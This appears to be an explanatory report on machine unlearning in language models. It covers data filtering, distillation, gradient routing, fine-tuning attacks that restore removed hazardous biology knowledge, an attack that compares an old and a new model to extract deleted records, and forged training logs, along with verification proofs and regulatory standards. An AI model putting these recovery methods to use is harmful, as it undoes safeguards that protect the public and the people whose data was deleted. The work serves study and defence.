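Running 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle in itself. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

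Filtering keeps facts out of a model's training data, but the model can still use those facts when a prompt supplies them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. Filtering also seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than general tendencies. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

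Filtering depends on labelling documents correctly, and labelling is error-prone. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Loosening a filter to keep more of the harmless science also lets more of the unwanted material through.

### Training a new model on the old one's outputs

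Most requests to forget something concern a model that has already been trained. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested what would happen if unlearning gave a model exactly the right outputs. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions until the two models' predictions were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it.

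A new model trained from random weights to copy the same predictions relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers saw the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from models that could also add and subtract. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers while one stores far more than the other.

Lee and colleagues first unlearn, then use distillation to train a new model to copy the unlearned model's predictions. This resembles turning a redacted page into an image and building a new PDF from the image, because the copy can include only what the redacted page displayed. The new model can still learn anything that the unlearned model's predictions reveal. In the arithmetic test, a model unlearned with RMU still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right, compared with 1.3% for a method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain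 as possible. The copy of the RMU model was also easier to retrain.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it, much as Siddiqui and colleagues did with image classifiers. The damaged weights are:

(1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. Distillation from the undamaged model then repairs the general abilities. A higher α makes the old knowledge harder to recover, but the repair requires more computing. At its strongest setting, the method resisted recovery as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

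For a large model, even 60% of the cost of retraining is usually too much. The method makes more sense for the many developers who already plan to distil a large model into one that is cheaper to run.

The evidence from a real model is weaker. Lee and colleagues tried the method on the version of Google's Gemma 2 with about 2 billion weights, setting α to 0.25 and using very little text for the repair. The method made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn than unlearning alone did, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off.

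Distillation can support a claim about a capability, but it gives no formal guarantee about one person's records, because the new model learned from a model that was trained on those records.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A developer can also decide during training where the unwanted knowledge will go. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to limit which weights each training example can change. Shilov and colleagues used a version of this method to train a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched those weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

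They then fine-tuned the model with reserved weights, along with other models, on a mixture that included biology. The RMU model matched an ordinary model at predicting biology text within 50 steps. The model with reserved weights took 350 steps, the same as a model whose training data had excluded biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Reserving weights slowed general learning by about 5% to 6%.

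Its main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved weights handle most of a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to change them more than the rest of the model. In one test, researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, including 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they removed the reserved weights, the model performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

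In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related design on models with up to 5 billion weights. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run produced a model that could work with any combination of modules, while filtering would need a separate run for each combination.

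They measured what remained by finding how far through its training an ordinary model reached the same performance on the removed subject. With half the labels missing, that point was 60% for their method and 85% for filtering. Much of the skill of predicting text on any subject is general knowledge of language, so even 60% doesn't necessarily mean the method failed. In a test on children's stories, a model that had never trained on one story topic still scored 65% on it.

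Their relearning test used about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, so it gives much less assurance against a determined attacker. They also didn't test whether the separation survives the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

Switching a module off only suppresses its knowledge, because switching the module back on restores it. A company that runs the model on its own servers may want this option, since it can leave the virology module on for approved laboratories. If the company publishes the weights, it has to delete the module first, just as a redactor has to delete a hidden layer from a PDF.

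### Making ordinary unlearning harder to reverse

These methods require access to the training process or a great deal of computing, so researchers are still trying to strengthen unlearning itself. According to Shankar and colleagues, unlearning is fragile partly because NPO leaves the weights at a point where even a small change can undo the forgetting. Smoothness-based methods train the model to withstand the small weight change that would most weaken the forgetting. But fine-tuning can move the weights further than that. When Lee and colleagues tested one of these methods with up to 500 steps of relearning, its protection weakened considerably.

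*Not All Change Is Damage* (October 2026) adds a stage to unlearning. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, harmful and harmless fine-tuning both restored less knowledge than they did after RMU alone, even when the attack could change every weight. The model also learned a new task better, which suggests that the method didn't work simply by making the model harder to train.

Improving on RMU is a low standard, though, because fine-tuning easily reverses RMU. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found that a later variant, Adaptive-RMU, regained 30 percentage points under a relearning attack, slightly more than RMU did.

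### What developers say about released models

Several developers say they filter training data for safety. OpenAI says in its documentation that it reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, from the training data for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in 2025. EleutherAI, the research group behind the filtering experiment, complained in its *Deep Ignorance* blog post that no company making such claims had described its method, the amount of data removed or the effect on the model.

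OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* gives evidence about what an attacker could do with the larger model. The company fine-tuned the model for dangerous biology and cybersecurity tasks, and its safety advisers concluded that even these versions didn't reach "High", the company's threshold for serious risk.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method. It noted that one of the four biology tests was especially important to the decision because results had exceeded the baselines in the other three, and it recommended more checks on that test. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones.

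This is the right kind of evidence for a claim about capability, because it sets a limit on what the model can do after a serious attack. It doesn't show how much hazardous knowledge the filter removed. To show that, OpenAI would have to compare the model with one trained on unfiltered data, which would be very expensive at this size. O'Brien and colleagues published both filtered and unfiltered models, so others can repeat their comparison, though none of the models is competitive with the best of its size.

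### Extracting data by comparing two models

Even perfect retraining can expose the deleted data if someone also has the old model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025), later retitled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, Wu, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a dataset, then started again from the original models and fine-tuned them without a tenth of the data. They gave an attacker both versions of the model and the beginning of each deleted passage.

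Suppose the attacker wants the diagnosis in a deleted medical record. The old model gives "flu" a probability of 40% and "asthma" 30%, so alone it would answer "flu". The new model still gives "flu" 40% but gives "asthma" only 10%. The drop in "asthma" suggests that the record said "asthma". The method divides each answer's old probability by its new one, raises the result to a power, and multiplies it by the new probability. With a power of 2, "asthma" scores 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 and "flu" scores 0.4 × 1² = 0.4.

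The table shows how often the attack reproduced the rest of a passage exactly:

| Data and model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC News, Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented medical records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The new models revealed almost nothing by themselves, so retraining had worked. For Llama 2, most of the leaked text came from the old model alone. For Phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model that had memorised less, the comparison roughly doubled the number of news passages recovered.

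These results may somewhat overstate how well an attacker would do. The researchers used the power that worked best on the news articles, which they could identify only because they had the right answers. But the same power also worked on other datasets.

The Justice Department caused a similar leak when it released a slideshow in six differently redacted copies, each exposing what another hid. Here the new model conceals the deleted record well, but comparing it with the old model shows which answers depended on that record.

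Wu and colleagues tried two defences. Adding unrelated text during retraining, up to ten times as much as they had deleted, helped only slightly. Adding random noise to the training could stop the attack, but the amount needed left the new model barely better than one without the fine-tuning.

*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar leak from image models. An attack that used the weights from both before and after unlearning reconstructed deleted chest X-rays with a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for an attack that used only the old model.

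### Detecting that a model has unlearned something

A black box on a page hides the words but shows where they were. Approximate unlearning can leave a similar trace, detectable even by someone who sees only the new model. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on outputs from ordinary models and from versions unlearned with RMU or NPO. It distinguished the two with more than 90% accuracy, even from responses to questions unrelated to the forgotten subject. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

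Accuracy depends on what the classifier is given. According to Paper Notes' summary of the work, *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a classifier tested on RMU was given only written answers to unrelated questions. It was right 96% of the time for a model with 34 billion weights, but only 54% for one with 7 billion, which is close to guessing. When the classifier was given the numbers the model computes just before choosing each word, its accuracy was generally above 90%. People who use a small model only through a chat window may therefore be unable to tell whether it has had information removed.

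A classifier trained this way might also react to any extra training. Someone who wants evidence of unlearning in particular should check that the classifier doesn't flag models fine-tuned on something harmless.

An attacker who knows that a model has unlearned something may have reason to try to recover it, and may also be able to work out what the developer removed. Deepak, Mou and colleagues, in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, warn that this could reveal sensitive training data and a company's internal policies, even if nobody can retrieve the forgotten content. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) lists stock refusals and sudden failures to predict ordinary text among the signs of unlearning.

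A model retrained without the data should show no such signs, because it behaves like any other model that was never trained on that data. Retraining therefore protects better against someone who has only the new model, but anyone with both versions can still compare them.

### Old checkpoints, published copies and search indexes

A developer can avoid the comparison attack only by removing sensitive material before releasing the first version. Withdrawing the old model after release is still worth doing, but it may come too late. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker who never had the old model's weights may have saved its word probabilities while it was online. A company can make the comparison harder by not giving users these probabilities.

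Publishing a retrained version of an open-weight model can slightly increase the risk to the people whose data it excludes, because anyone who kept the old version can compare the two. Publishing may still be the right choice, since new users will get a model without the data. But the developer can't claim that the data is safe from someone who kept the old version.

The developer also has to trace models made from the old one. A customer service model fine-tuned from it, or a smaller model distilled from it, may contain the same information, and unlearning in the old model doesn't change either one.

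Information has to be removed from search indexes separately. Many AI systems look up documents and put the relevant passages into the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues' test showed that a model can use such passages even if it never learned the subject. If a company retrains its model without a person's file but leaves the file in the index, the system will still give out the file's contents. Testers should try the system with search on and off to tell which part needs fixing.

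Filtering has limited effect on dangerous subjects because users can supply their own documents. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage for companies that keep their weights private, because these companies could store sensitive knowledge in a database and open it only to trusted users. Such a database is also much easier to correct than a model, because its operator can find a document and delete it.

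## Evidence that the deletion procedure was carried out

A developer can support a claim of forgetting with evidence of how it made the model, as well as with tests of the model itself. If a company can prove that it retrained without a customer's records, testers don't have to find a question that would reveal them. The company's word isn't enough, because it has an incentive not to retrain: retraining costs money, and losing data can make a model less accurate.

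*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides ways of verifying unlearning into behavioural and parametric checks. Behavioural checks examine how a model responds, such as by asking it questions or timing how fast it relearns. Parametric checks, including the (ε, δ) standard, examine its weights or records of how training changed them. Behavioural checks usually need few resources, and many need only a chat window, but none gives a formal guarantee. Parametric checks can give guarantees about individual records, but they are hard to run on large models and require weights or training logs that companies rarely share.

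### Two training runs that end at the same weights

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can confirm a deletion by examining the weights alone, because a developer can reach nearly the same weights with or without training on a given example.

Training usually uses minibatches, which are small groups of examples. At each step the optimiser updates the weights using the group's average gradient, and different groups can have the same average gradient.

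Suppose a model has a single weight, its estimate of how many times a patient visits a clinic each year. The weight starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the average of two patients' records. One patient, Alice, made nine visits.

| | Run with Alice | Run without Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Records in step 1 | 1 and 7 (average 4) | 3 and 5 (average 4) |
| Weight after step 1 | 2 | 2 |
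| Records in step 2 | 3 and 9 (average 6) | 5 and 7 (average 6) |
| Weight after step 2 | 4 | 4 |

Someone who sees only the final weight can't tell whether the company used Alice's record. If it did the first run, it could claim to have done the second.

A real network has too many weights for an exact match to be likely, but a company might get close. Thudi and colleagues tried this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They took training steps that had used a particular image and searched for minibatches without it that would have had almost the same effect. With 1,000 images in each minibatch, the two resulting sets of weights were only about 0.000001 apart. Smaller minibatches gave worse matches.

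A training log doesn't prove that a company carried out the deletion procedure. The log lists the minibatch used at each step and the resulting weights, so an auditor can repeat a step and compare. The auditor has to tolerate small differences because computers don't all round numbers in the same way. A company that wants to keep its old model can therefore take the genuine log of that model's training and replace the minibatches that contained the deleted example with others whose results fall within the tolerance. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a claim of unlearning should refer to a procedure, and that outsiders must be able to check that the developer followed it.

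*The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that forging a log is harder than this suggests. It proves that the set of data points that could replace a given one has size at most ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is the tolerance, d is the number of values in each data point, and r is roughly the number of directions in which a point can change with little effect on training. If ε is 0.01 and d − r is 100, the limit is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so a randomly chosen point would almost never work. The paper also cites experiments in which forged minibatches usually caused larger errors than ordinary rounding does, so an auditor could detect them. But a dishonest company could search all its data for a substitute instead of choosing one at random, and large collections of text contain many near-copies.

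A forged log may do Alice little harm. If the same weights could easily have come from other people's records, they can't reveal much about hers, and Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that forging resembles a privacy guarantee in this respect. The final weight of 4, for example, isn't evidence that Alice made nine visits. But even if the weights could have arisen without Alice's record, that may have been very unlikely. The (ε, δ) standard accounts for such probabilities, but it applies to the deletion procedure, so an auditor still needs evidence that the company followed that procedure.

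### How a cryptographic proof of deletion works

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to provide evidence that the deletion procedure was carried out, using two cryptographic tools called hashes and SNARKs. A hash is a short string calculated from data. Finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible, so a company that publishes a hash commits itself to the data without revealing it. A SNARK is a short proof that someone carried out a stated computation correctly, which other people can check without seeing all the inputs.

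The protocol works like this:

1. The company and its users agree on a training procedure and an unlearning procedure. The company publishes hashes of its starting model and of two empty lists, one for records in use and one for deleted records.
2. When the company trains the model, it publishes new hashes. It proves that the agreed procedure produced the new model from the records it committed to, and that none of the records it added is on the deleted list.
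3. When a user asks for a deletion, the company moves the record to the deleted list and runs the unlearning procedure. It proves that this produced the next model.
4. The company gives the user a proof that the record is on the deleted list. The earlier proofs show that the two lists have nothing in common, so the record is no longer in use.

The company also has to prove how it trained the original model, since otherwise it could perform the deletion on a model unrelated to the user's data. It has to prove every later update too, or it could quietly put the record back. Users must check all these proofs themselves or trust an auditor to do it.

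A valid proof is only as reassuring as the procedure it covers. The protocol works with retraining, but also with gradient ascent, which often leaves knowledge in the weights. In one test, Eisenhofer and colleagues deleted 10 of 100 records from a simple linear model. Generating the proof took almost five minutes for retraining but only 53 seconds for gradient ascent. A company could therefore save time by using the weaker method and still give its users a valid proof.

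Even the slower proof covered a tiny amount of training by the standards of a language model. The largest network in the study had four hidden neurons and about 50 weights, and it was trained with three passes through 100 records. Proving that the company had trained it correctly took 24 minutes, and checking the proof took nearly seven. In a separate test on linear models, proving time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset.

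Multiplying the number of weights by the number of examples gives a crude measure of computation. By that measure, each training run for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models was more than 10¹⁷ times larger than those in Eisenhofer and colleagues' experiments. Eisenhofer and colleagues did not try to optimise the proof system, but ordinary improvements won't make up a difference that large. A proof of a short fine-tuning run would be much smaller, though still far larger than any in their experiments.

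Another option is trusted hardware, since some processors have a protected area that can run a program and sign a statement of what it did. Xue and colleagues describe a system that uses such hardware with SISA, a training method that divides the data into parts and trains a separate model on each. To delete a record, the company retrains only the model that used it. But users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Eisenhofer and colleagues also point out that these protected areas have limited memory, may leak information, and are hard to combine with the graphics processors that companies use for training.

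### What a valid proof can miss

The protocol gives every record its own identifier, so if Alice's record also appears under another customer's name, deleting one copy leaves the other in use. A dishonest company could exploit this by inventing a user and adding Alice's data again. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that a public log of additions could help detect copies, but the log wouldn't show whether a copy came from a fake user or a real one who happened to submit the same data. They leave that problem unsolved, and they leave it to other researchers to work out how to prove that the company answers questions with the new model and not the old one.

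A company might also retrain without the deleted data but choose remaining examples that imitate the deleted ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on image classifiers in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*. The company in their experiments does retrain, so its log passes a replay that allows no discrepancies. They also tested a faster method that edits the original training log without retraining.

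They then applied a second check, in which a data owner plants marked images with wrong labels before training. After asking the company to delete them, the owner tests whether the mark still triggers the wrong answer. The scores below are for deleted images from the CIFAR-10 collection, with 100 as a perfect score:

| Model | Score on deleted images | Passes log replay | Passes planted-image check |
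|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | no | no |
| Honestly retrained | 83.6 | yes | yes |
| Retrained on chosen minibatches | 82.4 to 83.8 | yes | yes |
| Edited log | 100.0 | mostly, with a tolerance of 0.001 | no |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a dishonest company can pass both checks while keeping information about the deleted data, but their results support a weaker conclusion. The model that passed both checks did about as well on the deleted images as an honestly retrained one, so there is little sign that it kept anything. The clearest exception was on handwritten digits, where one version scored 98.2, compared with 96.4 for honest retraining and 99.5 for the original. The edited log preserved nearly everything, but the planted images exposed it. Its errors stayed below 0.001 in most steps but not all, so an auditor who applied that limit to every step might also have caught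 it.

The study also proves that the model retrained on chosen minibatches ends up near the best fit for the full dataset, including the deleted part. That is weak evidence of cheating, because an honestly retrained model would also end up near it if the company had deleted only a small share of the data. Choosing the minibatches took slightly longer than honest retraining, so a company has little reason to do it. The study is good evidence that an auditor shouldn't accept a log with a loose tolerance, but it doesn't show that a company can pass both checks while keeping much of what it claims to have deleted.

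Most people can't use the planted-image check. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that most such methods require changes to the data before training and cover only a small set of examples chosen in advance. If a model has already trained on someone's blog posts, it is too late to mark them.

### Random minibatches and permanent deletions

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cryptographic protocol that would stop a company from choosing its minibatches. The protocol picks them at random, using a function that outsiders can verify, and the company has to prove that it used those minibatches.

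The claim that the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues works only when every training step uses the whole dataset seems too strong, because they trained on one record at a time in their experiments, with any randomness coming from a seed in the agreed settings. But the protection depends on who chooses the seed, because a company that chooses it can try many seeds and keep the one whose minibatches suit it best.

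Wang and colleagues also make deletions permanent. The company commits to the full dataset once, and a bit for each record shows whether training may use it, with 1 meaning yes. Suppose Alice's record is the second of four and has been deleted, so the bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1. If the company later submits 1, 1, 1 and 0, the protocol keeps a 1 only where both lists have one, which gives 1, 0, 1 and 0. Alice's record stays out, and the fourth is removed too. Because the bits are private, other users can't see which records the company deleted or how many, whereas the earlier protocol reveals both.

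Random selection can't help if a near-copy of Alice's record is still in the dataset, because any minibatch containing the copy can have almost the same effect as one containing the original. Wang and colleagues propose that the company measure how closely each remaining example's effect on the weights matches the deleted one's, and flag close matches. A match doesn't prove cheating, because the copy may belong to someone who wants the company to keep it.

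### Systems designed for auditing

Papers from 2026 mostly treat verification as something a developer has to plan before training. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that replays and cryptographic proofs require a compatible training method and often require records that the developer must keep and share. Without this preparation, auditors can usually examine only the model's answers.

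*TrustErase* (2026) assigns verification to a central authority, which does the initial training and later checks that a company's model behaves as it should after a deletion. Users need much less cryptography this way, but they have to trust the authority, and the authority must be able to train the model.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* applies the idea to language models, including a Llama model with 3 billion weights. It argues that even full retraining can't demonstrate unlearning to an outsider unless the system also produces evidence of it. The paper reports that its method can provide this evidence without compromising privacy, although the only tests for leaks were attacks that use the model's outputs. It calls its definition of auditability a starting point, since researchers and regulators haven't agreed on what the evidence should show.

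### Claims that training records can support

Take the company that fine-tuned an open-weight model on customer service records and then had to delete 400 customers' data. With good records, it could support this claim:

> The fine-tuning run that produced the model with this hash started from the published open-weight model and used none of the 400 records on this list.

To check that the company carried out the deletion procedure, an auditor would need hashes of the starting model, the remaining dataset and the finished model. The auditor would also need the training code, the order of the minibatches, the random seed and a record of who chose it, and either a cryptographic proof or enough saved checkpoints to replay the run. Someone would also have to confirm that the model the company's customers are using has the same hash as the finished model.

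None of this would show that the 400 home addresses are absent from the model. The company's records don't cover how the original developer trained the open-weight model, and an address may appear in a record the company kept, such as a complaint from a neighbour. A tester still has to try to extract the addresses to find out whether the model can produce them. A test that recovers no addresses can't show that the company deleted the records.

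The company should also be careful about what it keeps as evidence, because the old model could still leak the deleted information. It doesn't need to keep that model, since an auditor can replay the new run with checkpoints from that run alone. A hash is enough to identify the old model, and nobody can extract a customer's address from it.

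## What regulators and researchers accept as proof

A company with careful tests of a model and full records of its training may still not know whether it has enough proof, because that depends on who is judging and for what purpose. Regulators and courts have begun to set standards for AI models, and older standards for wiped disks and anonymised data deal with much the same problem.

### Wiping a disk

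The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises federal agencies on how to wipe storage devices before reusing or discarding them. Its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) defines wiping as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". By this definition, whether a method succeeds depends on how well equipped the attacker is.

In the July 2025 draft of the guidelines, NIST describes three grades. The last column below adds a comparison with models that NIST doesn't make:

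| Grade | What it must withstand | Closest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Simple recovery through the user's ordinary interface | Suppression that holds up under questioning |
| Purge | State-of-the-art laboratory techniques, though the device may still be usable | Unlearning that holds up when attackers have the weights |
| Destroy | The same techniques, with the device left unable to store data | Deleting the model and every copy |

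A factory reset that only deletes the pointers to files can meet the lowest grade, as long as the user can't get the files back through the device's own interface. Under the draft, an owner can accept this grade for moderately sensitive data, knowing that a skilled person with enough time may recover some of it.

A disk can meet the middle grade even if the data is still on it. Some drives encrypt everything they store, so the owner can make the data unreadable in a fraction of a second by erasing the key. NIST accepts this because reading the disk would require breaking the encryption, and cryptographers have a good idea of how hard that is. So hiding information can be as good as removing it if recovery is known to be hard enough. Nobody has a comparable estimate for unlearning. RMU passed its designers' linear probes, but other researchers later reversed it with a little fine-tuning.

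The draft also warns against relying on this method if a copy of the key may exist elsewhere. An old checkpoint of a model poses the same problem.

NIST prefers wiping a whole device to wiping part of it, because data from one area may have spilled into another. It allows partial wiping when a data centre has to delete one customer's files from a shared drive, partly because the data centre keeps control of the drive. Unlearning is always partial in this sense, but a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that control.

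### The motivated intruder

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects organisations to test anonymised data by imagining someone who wants to identify the people in it. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes this "motivated intruder" as reasonably competent, with access to the internet, libraries and public records, and willing to ask around. The intruder could be a journalist, a stalker or an estranged partner. For valuable data, organisations should also consider intruders who have specialist equipment or are prepared to break the law. The guidance is under review following a change in UK data law in June 2025.

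An organisation has to rule out only the attacks that are reasonably likely, not every theoretical one. But the cheaper and easier an attack becomes, the more weight the organisation should give it. The guidance doesn't discuss fine-tuning, but by this reasoning a company that publishes a model's weights should assume that an intruder will fine-tune the model or simply store the weights at lower precision.

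The ICO allows for lucky guesses, much as comparison with a retrained reference model does. Its example is a bike-sharing service that publishes the approximate distance travelled by each bike. Someone who knows a keen cyclist might guess which bike that person rode, but many bikes have similar totals, so even a correct guess doesn't mean the service disclosed anything.

The result of the test can also become out of date. In another of the ICO's examples, a public authority releases yearly statistics about the people in a programme. In the fourth year it refuses to release them, because there are fewer participants, a high-profile event has given people a reason to identify them, and press reports have made that easier. Withholding later releases doesn't solve the problem for a model that people have already downloaded, because the organisation can't withdraw their copies.

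### Anonymous models in EU law

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, has applied a similar test to AI. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so a company has a strong reason to argue that its model is anonymous. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), unlawful training would not count against the model's later use if the company had then truly anonymised the model.

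To qualify, the company has to show that, for every person whose data it used, the likelihood of someone extracting that data directly from the model is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining it by asking questions, deliberately or by accident. Filtering the model's answers reduces only the second likelihood. Assessing either one means considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used", a phrase the ICO's guidance also uses, so an authority may demand less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one.

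The standard applies to each person, so a low average leak rate doesn't show that a model meets it. A 1% leak rate across 400 customers could mean that the model reveals four people's addresses every time someone asks. The opinion gives no figure for "insignificant" and doesn't require a comparison with a retrained model. It covers inaccurate personal details that a model has inferred, which a tester who marks only correct answers would miss.

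The EDPB says that passing tests against particular attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It wants records of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, and of the threats the company considered. If an authority can't confirm from these records that the company's measures worked, it can find that the company failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

Unlearning is a small part of the opinion, listed among extra safeguards that may help to justify using people's data. These safeguards include letting people report when a model repeats their details and explain how to reproduce the fault. The EDPB refers to techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", and doesn't treat their use as proof that the data is gone.

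### Orders to delete the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has avoided the question of what a model retains by ordering companies to delete the model. In 2021 it settled a case that accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those pictures and the face-recognition models it had developed from users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data that one of its apps had collected from children without their parents' consent.

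These orders depend on how a company made a model, not on what the model can reveal. They are meant to stop a company from keeping what it gained by breaking the rules, so evidence that the model had forgotten the photos would have been irrelevant.

Deleting a model makes sense when it was built mainly from the disputed data. But Bogen and colleagues think it would be extreme to read the GDPR as requiring a whole large language model, trained on text by millions of people, to be deleted at one person's request. The EDPB lets authorities order a model's erasure only if this is proportionate, and they can consider whether retraining would be enough.

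### Does a model contain the works it learned from?

Two courts considered this in November 2025 and gave seemingly opposite answers. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors, arguing that the company's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court essentially agreed, though it rejected a separate claim about wrongly attributing altered lyrics to the authors.

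According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in the models and held that this was itself a form of copying. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court accepted that training data is hard to remove from a model but still left it to the provider to prevent further infringement. The law firm suggests filters, among other measures. A filter would stop ChatGPT from reciting the lyrics but leave them in the weights, and the court had found that storing them there was also an infringement.

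In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). The judge still had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures that had been imported into the UK, and she held that it wasn't. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, she wrote that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns learned in training.

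The two findings of fact are compatible. A language model could have memorised nine sets of lyrics while an image model stored none of the pictures in dispute. The courts also applied different laws. But the London judge's description of weights would also fit OpenAI's models, because a model can hold a song as patterns learned in training and still recite it word for word.

Neither case involved unlearning, and simple questions were enough to elicit the lyrics in the Munich case, so the court did not have to decide how easily a model must output lyrics for them to be "reproducibly contained". Hu and colleagues' unlearned model completed Harry Potter passages well only after they fine-tuned it. It is an open question whether such a model still contains the passages in the court's sense, and OpenAI would need an answer if it tried to comply with the ruling by unlearning.

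Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). Getty got permission to appeal later that month. The judge called the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model "both novel and important", in remarks published by Mondaq. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if nobody made an actual copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026.

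The EU's highest court may also affect the outcome in Germany. An adviser to that court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini models give infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. This suggestion concerns the models' output, so it matters whether or not their weights count as a copy.

### Reliable suppression for a hosted model

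Four positions on what should count as forgetting recur in these standards and in the research. The most lenient is that suppression is enough if it works reliably and the developer runs the model on its own servers. Users can then only ask the model questions, which is the lowest of the four levels of access. The developer can limit the number of questions, watch for leaks and fix them, or switch the model off. If no user can get at the information, it is hard to see what harm it does by remaining in the weights.

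European law has accepted this kind of remedy before. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's top court required Google to remove certain links from search results within the EU and to take measures that at least "seriously discourage" people there from finding them another way. Google didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying information.

Bogen and colleagues also give the best argument for caring about output first. A model retrained without someone's phone number could still produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. They think that for many purposes, people really want suppression. They make an exception for illegal material such as child sexual abuse images, where removal may be necessary but not sufficient.

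But a hosted model doesn't always stay on its host's servers. Employees can reach the weights, and thieves may steal them. The EDPB expects companies to consider unintended access. Suppression can also require a company to keep what it is hiding, as with the Spiderman filter. Facebook once asked people to upload intimate images of themselves so that it could recognise and block copies.

### Surviving a stated list of attacks

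Many researchers would instead require a claim to survive particular attacks, with stated limits on access and effort, as NIST's grades do. This gives developers a definite target and critics a way to disprove the claim. It also rewards progress, since a method that survives 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is more useful than one that fails after 50, even if neither is perfect. Researchers can apply this standard without settling what it means for weights to contain a fact.

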